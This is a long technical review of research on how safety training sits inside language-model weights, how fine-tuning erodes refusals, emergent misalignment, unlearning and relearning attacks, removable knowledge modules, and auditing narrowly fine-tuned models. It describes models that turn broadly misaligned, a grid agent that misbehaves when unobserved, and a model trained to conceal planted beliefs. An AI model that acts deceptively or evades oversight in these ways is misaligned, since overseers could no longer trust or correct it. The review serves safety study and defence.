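Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a safety-specific part of the weights in five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with about 1 to 7 billion weights. They used singular value decomposition to split the difference between each base model and its aligned version into directions, ranked by how much of the change each one accounts for. The top directions formed the candidate safety subspace. Alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions, so they built a second candidate by fine-tuning base models on safe answers alone.

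Later fine-tuning changes the weights again, and projection splits that change into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it. Suppose the subspace is the east–west line on a map, and fine-tuning moves the weights 3 steps east and 4 steps north. Keeping only the inside part leaves the 3 steps east, and removing it leaves the 4 steps north. If the subspace were specific to safety, training on harmful answers should move the weights mostly east or west, and training on maths should move them mostly north or south.

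Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the models on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful answers. About the same share of the weight change fell inside the subspace in both cases, and a random subspace of equal size contained about as much.

The top directions affected behaviour more than random ones, but this was true for both maths training and training on harmful answers. In Llama 3.2 1B, keeping only the part of the maths update in the top quarter of directions raised maths accuracy from 13% to 21%, while keeping a random quarter raised it to 16–17%. For training on harmful answers, the top quarter raised the harmfulness score, rated from 1 to 5 by another language model, from 2.80 to 3.29, while a random quarter raised it to 3.05–3.11. Moving the weights in the top directions seems to change a model a lot, whatever the training teaches.

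### Filtering a mixture of maths and harm

In a more realistic test, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 20% harmful examples and 80% maths. A good safety filter would take the harm out of the resulting change and leave the maths. Instead, harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together as the researchers removed more directions. The table gives the results before fine-tuning, with half of the directions kept, and with the full update:

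| Model | Maths accuracy (%): before / half / full | Harmfulness: before / half / full |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 / 25 / 37 | 2.80 / 3.05 / 3.60 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 / 25 / 30 | 1.74 / 2.15 / 3.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47 / 52 / 60 | 1.55 / 1.79 / 2.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61 / 65 / 73 | 1.47 / 1.69 / 1.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74 / 75 / 81 | 1.30 / 1.60 / 1.96 |

With half of the directions, the Llama models kept half of their gain in maths and about 31% of the rise in harmfulness, while the Qwen models kept only 14–38% of the gain and 39–45% of the rise. Random directions did about as well, with maths accuracy within 3 points of the figures in the table and slightly lower harmfulness in the Qwen models. Choosing directions by what safety training had changed therefore gave no reliable advantage.

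Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether the filter lowered harmfulness in two of the Qwen models by making them incoherent or overcautious. It didn't, since the models' general knowledge stayed steady and they rarely refused harmless prompts.

They also compared the main directions of different weight updates. If safety had its own subspace, alignment training and harmful training should both use it, since one increases refusal and the other reduces it. But the largest overlap was between the maths update and the harmful update. In models trained only on safe answers, the largest overlap was between the maths update and the safety update.

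This is good evidence against defences that filter fine-tuning through the largest directions of the alignment update, but weaker evidence that safety training has no part of the weights to itself. The method ranks directions by the size of the change, so a small change that is crucial for refusal could rank low. It considers only linear subspaces, and usefulness here mostly means performance on maths. The models are also small, and the weight-based tests cover only changes made by fine-tuning.

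### Evidence for a compact mark

Earlier work found that refusal depends strongly on a low-dimensional signal in a model's activations. One group also traced safety behaviour to under 3% of a model's weights, but freezing those weights did not preserve the behaviour during fine-tuning.

The strongest evidence comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They looked for weights that help a model produce harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. In models with 8 to 32 billion weights, zeroing only 0.0005–0.001% of them sharply reduced harmful answers, even under attacks that got past the models' refusals. For the smallest model, that is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights. Weights chosen using requests for malware also mattered for hate speech and other kinds of harm.

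The models kept most of their other abilities, although they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions about finance. The same method could not isolate factual knowledge, so it doesn't make everything look separable.

Alignment seems to create much of this separation. Base models showed less of it, and across checkpoints from one model's training, it grew mainly once the model was trained to prefer good answers to bad ones. Larger models also showed more separation.

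However, the compact set of weights that Orgad and colleagues found is used to produce harmful answers, not to refuse. Models without these weights could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Retraining on harmful examples also restored much of the harmful behaviour, so most of the underlying knowledge had survived.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Orgad and colleagues chose individual weights by their effect on harmful answers and left out any that ordinary tasks needed. Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by size, which could easily miss so few weights.

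### Steering safety training around other skills

Safety training can also damage a model's other abilities. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tried to prevent this by changing the training itself. Each training step follows a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. They computed gradients on a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers, and turned these into two directions, u₁ and u₂, at right angles and of length 1. They then replaced the safety gradient g with

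g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂.

The product g · u₁ measures how far the safety step would move the weights along u₁. Subtracting that movement leaves a step that, if small enough, reduces the safety error without changing the error on the helpful and truthful examples.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on two models, which first learned from example answers and then from pairs of better and worse answers. These are some of the scores, where higher is better:

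| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B: original / ordinary safety training / projection | Llama 3.1 8B: original / ordinary safety training / projection |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (StrongReject) | 44.8 / 95.5 / 97.1 | 56.6 / 99.9 / 94.5 |
| Safety (WildChat) | 16.0 / 65.8 / 63.6 | 15.8 / 59.4 / 45.8 |
| Following instructions | 64.3 / 51.9 / 64.0 | 67.3 / 43.3 / 57.7 |
| Short factual questions | 3.3 / 0.5 / 3.0 | 1.9 / 0.3 / 3.3 |
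| Academic knowledge | 73.5 / 72.1 / 70.6 | 71.1 / 69.0 / 70.0 |

The recovery in following instructions is substantial, and for Qwen it cost almost no safety. Llama gave up more, especially on WildChat.

Sun and colleagues report a headline figure, the average gain over the original model, that rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. This figure is less informative because it averages relative changes across ten tests, so a test with very low scores can dominate it. The short factual questions alone account for about 7.5 of Qwen's 8.8 extra points, and for more than Llama's entire improvement.

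The method avoids two directions among billions, so safety training can still use almost all the others. Its success shows that weight changes along a few directions cause some of the damage to other skills, but it doesn't show that safety has its own region of the weights.

The directions to avoid also change during training. In one experiment with Qwen, the score on factual questions was 3.35% when Sun and colleagues recalculated the directions every five steps and 1.50% when they never recalculated them. The score was 1.57% without any projection, so the old directions no longer helped with this skill.

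### A switch and the machinery behind it

Refusal can depend on a simple signal even if the model uses many weights, spread across the network, to compute it. Suppose a model computes one number for how harmful a request seems, and refuses when the number is high. Computing that number may take knowledge of chemistry, slang and people's intentions, which the model also uses for harmless questions. Fine-tuning on another task could disturb the weights that store this knowledge, or the ones that turn the number into a refusal.

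Ponkshe and colleagues similarly note that a direction in the activations can strongly influence refusal in one fixed model without being a safety subspace that survives further training.

Fine-tuning may weaken safety behaviour mostly by damaging the connection between a model's internal representation of safety and its answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning left this representation in place but disrupted the late layers that determine whether it leads to a refusal. This is similar to disconnecting the red neuron from the speech output in the two-squares network.

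Even if safety training changes only a compact part of the weights, that part might be hard to protect. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) presents a mathematical argument that alignment concentrates in a few directions where small movements do a lot of damage. Fine-tuning may start at right angles to these directions, but the curvature of the fine-tuning task's error surface then bends its path towards them. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long causes 16 times the loss. A defence that checks the direction of fine-tuning only at the start would miss this later change in direction.

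### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a model behave badly in areas unrelated to the training data, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

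The spread from insecure code to other behaviour is a kind of transfer between tasks. In Holton and colleagues' experiment, networks that learned a slightly different rule for new plants also applied it to the old ones. A language model trained on insecure code might similarly learn something broader, such as how a careless or malicious author would write, and apply it elsewhere. The security-course result fits this explanation, because the code stayed the same while its apparent purpose changed.

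*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found features for such characters in a model's activations, including a "toxic persona" feature with a particularly strong influence on emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment also occurred in models without safety training, so losing that training can't be the whole explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened features for deception and manipulation in four models, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant.

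Harmful behaviour learned in fine-tuning transfers unevenly to other prompts, and the transfer is partly predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activations to measure how far prompts were from the training data. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be worse on closer prompts. The average correlation between distance and a rating of how evil the answers were was −0.73. This figure uses the layer with the strongest correlation each time, but the pattern held in many layers.

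Changing the format of the training data but not its content reduced misalignment by about half on average. The direction that best captured misalignment also depended on the data. In one model, the direction for bad medical advice was very similar to the one for bad financial advice (0.77, where 1 means identical) but unrelated to the one for insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Misalignment may therefore have no single location in a model.

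Orgad and colleagues also removed a small set of weights before fine-tuning and found less emergent misalignment afterwards, although the models still learned the narrow bad behaviour. Removing weights chosen with one kind of bad training often reduced the misalignment from another kind. But all three kinds (medical, financial and sporting) consisted of advice, and Li and colleagues found the most similarity between advice datasets, so the result may not extend to less similar training data.

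Nadaf compared interventions on activations and on weights in a single model. Blocking a persona subspace in the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Keeping weight updates out of the same persona subspace made almost no difference (26.6%, against 26.7% without the intervention). The two experiments trained different sets of weights, so the comparison isn't exact. Blocking the activations also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was trained on, so it may have prevented misaligned answers that way rather than by stopping the model from generalising from the advice.

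Some of the effect may come from incidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the answers were matched in length, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

### Is safety erosion ordinary forgetting?

Alssum and colleagues attribute the erosion of safety to catastrophic forgetting. On this account, refusing is a skill like any other, and fine-tuning on maths damages it just as learning the twos addition facts damaged the ones in McCloskey and Cohen's network. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) also counts emergent misalignment as forgetting. That seems too broad, since forgetting alone doesn't explain why a model would acquire a particular bad character.

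Forgetting is a plausible explanation for the loss of refusals. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which safety suffered more when task training came after safety training than when it came before, as we would expect from forgetting.

Alssum and colleagues tested whether standard remedies for forgetting also preserve safety. Replay mixes in stored safety examples and trains the model to give its old outputs on them. Gradient projection changes an update if it would increase the error on those examples. Weight protection penalises changes to weights that matter for safety. The table shows the results for Llama 2 after fine-tuning on harmless data:

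| Method | Harmful requests that succeeded: maths / code (%) | Score on the new task: maths / code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 46.4 | 24.8 / 20.7 |
| Replay | 0.5 / 0.5 | 22.0 / 18.9 |
| Gradient projection | 0.9 / 0.4 | 22.6 / 20.7 |
| Weight protection | 44.8 / 8.7 | 23.8 / 8.5 |

Replay and gradient projection both work well here. When 10% of the maths data was harmful, only 2.3% of harmful requests succeeded after replay, compared with 16.6% after gradient projection. But the replay model also refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, so some of replay's protection may come from making the model refuse more often in general.

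These results show that the remedies transfer, but they don't establish that the cause is the same, since practising refusals should help regardless of why the model stopped refusing. Weight protection is more informative about the cause, because it depends on the weights that matter for safety being able to stay fixed while the model learns something else. It preserved little safety during maths training, and during code training the model gained less than half the skill it would have gained without protection. This fits the view that safety and general learning share weights, although a better measure of which weights matter might have improved the results.

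In one version of the shared-cause proposal, safety erodes because a few fine-tuning examples have gradients that conflict with the safety gradients. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found comparable damage from data without such examples, so this conflict can cause erosion but isn't necessary for it. Forgetting could still happen in other ways, for example through the curvature described in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*.

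A direct test would compare refusal with an ordinary skill in the same language model, but nobody appears to have published one. The model would need to have learned both equally recently and thoroughly. Safety training may also mainly affect the first few words of an answer, which fine-tuning can easily change. This could be another reason refusals are fragile, so the skill should affect the opening words too. One example might be a habit of starting every answer about history with a date. If fine-tuning on maths erased that habit as quickly as it erased refusals, and the same changes inside the model predicted both losses, the case for a common cause would be much stronger.

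## Training a model so that one capability can be removed

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge, so anyone who fine-tunes away the refusals can reach it. Developers who publish a model's weights have a particular reason to remove the knowledge, because they can't control what others do with the weights. They can try to remove it from a finished model, or train the model so that the knowledge collects in a part of the network they can later delete.

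### Unlearning after ordinary training

One common unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes a model to push its activations for dangerous text towards a fixed random direction, so that they are no longer useful. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested RMU and newer methods on Llama 3.1 8B. They used multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, where guessing scores 25%.

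They also tried to bring the knowledge back. They divided the material into two sets that revealed as little as possible about each other, and made the model unlearn both. Then they retrained it on the larger set and tested it on the smaller one. Retraining couldn't have taught the model much about the smaller set, so a recovery there means that the knowledge had survived. These were the percentages of correct answers:

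| Unlearning method | Hazardous questions, after unlearning | Hazardous questions, after retraining | General knowledge, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with two additions | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

RMU lowered the model's general-knowledge score by 12 points, and retraining restored about 90% of what RMU had removed. MLP Breaking makes the outputs of MLP blocks on dangerous text as different as possible from the original outputs. It did less damage than RMU but was just as easy to reverse.

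Xiao and colleagues trace the quick recovery to a few directions along which the activations vary most. Many different texts share these directions, so retraining on one set of facts also restores others. In their simplified analysis, T steps of retraining reverse a share of about

1 − exp(−cvT)

of the change along a direction, where v is the variance of the activations along it and c is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The two additions therefore steer unlearning away from the high-variance directions. By the formula, longer retraining would recover the rest too, but Xiao and colleagues argue that the training signals along the low-variance directions are too inconsistent for that. Unlearning is clearly improving, though one type of attack is a limited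 test.

A general knowledge test can miss damage to knowledge closely related to what was meant to be removed. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between. After the unlearning method RMU was applied to Llama 3.1 8B, the model's perplexity was about 10,000 times higher on hazardous text, about 100 times higher on related text that it should still have predicted well, and unchanged on Wikipedia articles.

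Ordinary training may make it difficult to remove a capability cleanly. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on children's stories and repeated 100 of the stories 128 times, so that the models memorised them. In another version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. Deleting the neurons that seemed responsible for the memorised text damaged the model more when that text was a story than when it was a random string. With one method of choosing the neurons, deletion removed the random strings very effectively but worked poorly on the stories.

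Ghosal and colleagues propose that a model memorises a natural story partly with the features it already uses to understand stories. Gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights, which favours this reuse. They proved that training a simplified network does not reach the solution that stores the memorised text separately.

Unlearning methods also mostly change the wrong weights. In *LACUNA* (2026), Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues planted the personal details of invented people in known weights of two language models, with 1 and 7 billion weights. They scored each unlearning method by how well its changes picked out the weights that held the details, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three methods scored only 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses well. A simple method restricted to the right weights scored 0.915,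 and it leaked the fewest addresses when attacked with further fine-tuning. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the best ordinary method resisted the attack equally well, so precise targeting helps but isn't always necessary.

Nobody has such a map of the weights for an ordinary model, and even with one, we could not separate knowledge from skill if they share weights.

### Reserving weights for one topic

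Selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering*, fixes the location of a topic before training starts. In their main experiment, they removed biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. The procedure has four steps:

1. Reserve some weights in every layer for biology. The researchers set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons.
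2. When training on an article labelled as biology, calculate the updates for all weights as usual, but apply only those for the reserved weights.
3. On a tenth of the other articles, switch the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Train the whole model normally on the remaining articles.
4. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

The whole network still helps to predict the biology articles in step 2, so the reserved weights don't have to learn English again and can be few.

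The idea came from gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) described in *Gradient Routing*. Their version blocks the error signal at the outputs of chosen neurons, in only some layers. The signal then can't travel through those neurons to earlier layers, which distorts the updates of other weights. The connections leading out of the blocked neurons also keep changing, so some of what the model learns about the topic ends up in weights that the developer will keep. Selective masking avoids both problems by calculating every update normally and then discarding the unwanted ones.

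Removing a capability with gradient routing could also worsen a model's performance on ordinary text. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and directed the updates for 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After the researchers briefly trained the model on web text to repair the damage and retrained it on two hazardous documents, the increases were 0.18 on hazardous text and 0.03 on web text. The final removal was therefore selective but modest. It extended beyond the 20 words, since the error on hazardous text was still 0.17 higher when the researchers left those words out of the calculation.

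### Removal, relearning and missing labels

The main alternative to isolating a topic is data filtering, which leaves the dangerous text out of training. Shilov and colleagues compared their method, selective masking, with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any level of general ability, selective masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. The masked model's error on the neighbouring sciences was between those of the two filtered models.

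Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology. The model that had unlearned biology through RMU matched an ordinary model on biology after 50 steps. The weakly filtered model needed 325 steps, and the strictly filtered and selectively masked models both needed 350. The selectively masked model may have recovered slowly partly because it was weaker overall. When they compared it with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, the two recovered similarly in the later stages.

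Training with selective masking took about 5% or 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. The extra computing seems to have been greater in a second experiment, which removed Spanish from a model with 64 million weights trained on English and Spanish stories. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the final model was about as good at English as a filtered model was 80% of the way through its training.

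The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. In one bilingual run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. A filter would have left all of these tokens in the training data. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. With perfect labels, filtering worked slightly better.

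Cloud and colleagues attribute this tolerance to what they call absorption. Once the reserved weights handle Spanish well, they also help to predict unlabelled Spanish text, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct. In support of this, Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more, relative to their size, than it changed the others. Leakage also fell as models grew, though they tested only models with 8 to 64 million weights.

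### Several removable topics at once

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several topics, so that a developer could give virologists a version of the model that knows virology and give the public one that doesn't. For each topic, they added a small MLP module to every layer. Text about virology always updates the virology module, but it updates the rest of the model only some of the time. Updating the rest of the model more often improves the model's knowledge of virology but makes that knowledge harder to remove.

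A model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching modules on or off gave results close to those of five models trained separately on filtered data, which together took five times as much computing to train.

When half of the training data had no labels, the model without the relevant modules predicted text on the removed topics as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model does after 85%. Much of the ability to predict a virology paper is just the ability to predict English, so the 60% figure doesn't necessarily mean that the removal failed.

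When the labels were complete, a simpler approach worked as well as isolating topics during pretraining. Roland and colleagues trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each topic. These add-ons worked less well in combination, and missing labels hurt them as much as they hurt filtering. The case for isolating topics during pretraining therefore depends largely on how incomplete the labels are.

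### Memorization sinks

Ghosal and colleagues also tested a form of gradient masking and found two faults. The repeated text also teaches general skills, but the general neurons received no updates from it, so they learned less. The rest of the model also came to depend on the memorisation neurons, so deleting them made the model's other predictions worse. Step 3 of selective masking should reduce this dependence, because it trains the model without the reserved weights.

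The memorization sinks method lets all text update a shared set of neurons, which made up 70% of the MLP neurons in the small experiments. The rest are sinks. Each document has an identification number that switches on the same selection of sinks whenever the document appears. Between appearances, other text overwrites much of what the shared neurons have memorised about the document, while its sinks keep more because they are active less often. The sinks therefore reduce the error on the document, so training pushes the shared neurons less strongly to memorise it again. General skills still build up in the shared neurons because many documents reinforce them.

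Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the models' error on memorised stories and on new ones. After the deletion, their error on new stories was no worse than that of models that had seen each story only once. Up to half of the gap could remain, however, and the researchers did not test whether an attacker could extract what was still memorised.

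This method only requires people to recognise repeated text, not to decide which text is dangerous. In small models, it still worked when 10% of the repeats had the wrong number, but much less well at 50%. However, it targets word-for-word memory, and a model can know how to culture a pathogen without remembering any document exactly.

### Removable experts in a trained model

All these methods require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead moved hazardous knowledge within models that already had it. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them (eight of 256 in Qwen3.5 35B).

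Jin and colleagues added eight new experts to every layer. They copied these from experts that the router chose more often for hazardous text than for general text, and weakened the originals. In further training, hazardous text updated only the new experts. The new experts were unavailable during training on general text, which updated only the old ones. This used catastrophic forgetting to gradually remove some of the old experts' hazardous knowledge. Extra penalties trained the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.

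Deleting the new experts left much of the knowledge behind, so the researchers followed it with a light round of RMU. The table gives percentages of correct answers for Qwen3.5, with a separately tuned RMU for comparison:

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| New experts deleted, then light RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |
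| The same, after fine-tuning | 63.0 | 79.4 |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts in place, then deleted | 42.8 | 78.7 |
| RMU alone | 44.1 | 82.4 |
| RMU alone, after fine-tuning | 78.3 | 82.0 |

The new experts hold much of the knowledge. Putting them back into the cleaned model raised its hazardous biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%. In a second model, Intern-S2, deleting them lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9%.

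Jin and colleagues emphasise the rise in score from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with RMU's rise from 44.1% to 78.3%. But the developer only gets 42.8% by fine-tuning the model while the new experts are still there to absorb hazardous knowledge, then deleting them. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the 63.0% reached by fine-tuning the cleaned model directly is the better guide to what happens after release. The fine-tuning data also left out life sciences, so a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge would probably recover more.

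Results also varied between models. In Intern-S2, the score reached 55.0% even when the developer fine-tuned the model before deleting the experts. The same procedure removed cybersecurity knowledge more effectively, leaving scores of 27–34% across three models.

After biology removal, general knowledge scores fell mainly in neighbouring subjects. Biology and health make up 15% of the test questions but accounted for 57–75% of the drop. RMU alone did not reduce Qwen3.5's general knowledge, though it did reduce Llama's in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, so the side effects of unlearning depend heavily on the model and the settings.

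### Behaviours that are hard to label

Absorption can make up for missing labels, but someone still has to name the capability and collect examples of it. Before researchers discovered emergent misalignment, nobody would have thought to isolate insecure code to keep a model from praising dictators. Moving knowledge into new experts after training lets developers decide later what to isolate, but they still need a collection of hazardous text.

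This approach suits knowledge of a subject, because a text's subject is usually clear from the text itself. Dishonesty is harder to label, because a false answer may be a lie or a mistake and the label would have to distinguish them. Isolating what a model learns from descriptions of lying, such as those in novels and court reports, would mainly isolate its knowledge about lies, which it needs to recognise them.

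Cloud and colleagues did isolate something like a disposition in a very simple setting. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid that contained a diamond and a ghost, and they wanted it to go only to the diamond. They could check which one it had reached on only some squares, and the agent could see which squares those were. Ordinary reward training taught it to avoid the ghost when they could check and to go to a nearby ghost when they couldn't. They then gave the network a separate module for each destination and used the checked cases to update only the matching module. With the diamond module alone in control, the agent headed for diamonds even when nobody could check. When they could check 5% of the squares, this method worked about as well as the other methods with six times as much checking.

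The result is encouraging because the agent had an incentive to behave differently when unobserved, as a deceptive model would. But there were only two outcomes, each check was always correct, and either module could control the agent by itself. A language model would still have to answer coherently after its tendency to deceive was removed.

For protective behaviours, isolation could even backfire. If refusals had their own module, anyone with the weights could delete it.

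### Rebuilding a removed capability

A model may be able to use its general skills to reconstruct part of what a developer deletes. Cloud and colleagues note that ordinary biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. Removing all of that knowledge would make the model useless for biology, but if only the specialised part is removed, the model might work out what was removed. Similarly, researchers could rebuild one arithmetic skill from the subnetworks for two others in networks trained with a penalty on connections.

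A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Data filtering has this weakness, and Shilov and colleagues expect selective masking to have it too, so they recommend using masking as one of several defences.

Most of the models were too small for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities, so it is hard to say how serious these problems are. Both Shilov et al. and Roland et al. measured how well a model predicts text on the removed topic, which is only a rough guide to whether it could help someone make a weapon. The largest model that Roland et al. pretrained with removable modules had 5 billion weights. The gap between removed and retained topics widened as their models grew, but they don't know whether that continues in much larger models, or whether the separation survives later training to follow instructions and refuse requests. The largest weight changes from that later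 training are not specific to safety.

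## Finding and monitoring a behaviour trained among others

An auditor of a finished model may not know which behaviours to look for, and has to discover what the model learned before anyone can locate or remove it. The designers of a monitor know what it should detect, but the monitor has to classify every conversation, including kinds they never tested it on.

### Traces of narrow training

The most direct evidence on discovery comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 models with narrow fine-tuning. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six had learned the kinds of bad advice that cause emergent misalignment, six played a guessing game about a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats. The researchers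 compared each model with its version from before the fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of random web text and recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each piece.
2. They subtracted the old activations from the new ones and averaged the differences over all the texts, which gave one direction for each of the five positions.
3. They turned each direction into words by inserting it into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a token, then noting which tokens the model considered most likely.
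4. They added the direction to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning changed.

The differences were related to cakes or cats even though the web text was not. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens from step 3 were relevant to the subject, depending on the model and the kind of fine-tuning. In step 4, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model with the cat preference wrote about cat-themed coffee.

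Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent, a language model that carries out an investigation by itself, and let it send five prompts to both versions of the model. The agent identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33 models, and also worked out much more specific details for 30%. The best agent without the results could send 50 prompts, but it identified at least the broad subject for only 39% and worked out the specific details for only 1%. An agent that had the results but could send no prompts still identified at least the broad subject for 82%.

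The agent did about as well in some harder tests, where the "before" version was the base model, which had had no chat training. The differences between the two versions then included everything that chat training had changed, along with the traces.

Ordinary chat training, by contrast, left little or no trace that this method could detect. Training on a somewhat broader domain fell in between. This might mean that a behaviour is harder to find when it is learned among many others, since chat training covers many tasks at once. But the method averages over unrelated texts to find a single subject, and chat training doesn't have one, so the method would find nothing.

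### Why a little unrelated text hides the trace

If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by always favouring text about cakes. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation on three small models by replacing the fine-tuned model's activity along the trace with the original model's. All three then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well, and two predicted ordinary web text better. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much that almost any replacement of this kind disrupted it.

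If constant leaning causes the trace, adding unrelated training text should weaken it. The researchers added between 4,000 and 80,000 pieces of web text to a fixed set of 40,000 documents with false facts. Even 4,000 pieces reduced the trace considerably. With equal numbers of web texts and false documents, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the broad subject.

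This drop is steeper than simple averaging would produce. Suppose the model could learn only one fixed lean towards cakes for all text, and training minimised squared error. The best lean would then be proportional to the share of cake documents, so it would be 91% of full strength at 1:0.1 and 33% at 1:2. But in Llama 3.2 1B the trace disappeared at 1:0.1, and at 1:2 adding the direction had almost no effect in any of the three models. This is probably because the models learned to distinguish the two kinds of text and to lean towards cakes only where cakes were relevant. An auditor who looked only at unrelated text would then miss the behaviour, even though it would be no more deeply hidden in the network than before.

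Mixing also weakened the false beliefs. They weakened most in Llama 3.2 1B, the model whose trace disappeared first, so its fainter trace may just reflect weaker learning. In the other two models the beliefs weakened much less, and the traces still shrank. Weaker learning therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, but it makes the size of the effect uncertain. A cleaner experiment would train on each mixture until the beliefs were equally strong, then compare the traces.

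### Several behaviours in one model

Some of the failure at 1:1 was due to the method. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions' predictions instead of their activations. At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, including tokens it would almost never choose. *Diff Mining* listed the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most at each position, then found the tokens that appeared on the most lists. In one family of cake models, this produced more relevant tokens than the earlier method at every ratio up to 1:2, and agents that used the tokens also earned better grades. Training on the subject had still changed the model's predictions at 1:1, but among tokens too unlikely to appear in its answers.

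The same method gives early evidence about models with more than one trained behaviour to find. Kocher and colleagues applied it to a model that had learned false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code, grouping together tokens whose scores rose in the same contexts. One group contained words for baking in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly words related to code, with a stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the invented documents. The grouping separated the two subjects, but it also picked out this accidental feature of the training data, and an auditor would have to work out which groups reflected the false facts.

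A harder case was a Llama model with 70 billion weights, trained to treat 52 false claims about reward models as true. Reward models are the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and one claim was that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The developers had also trained the model not to reveal that it had learned these claims. A single pass over web text still produced tokens related to at least a third of the claims, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin".

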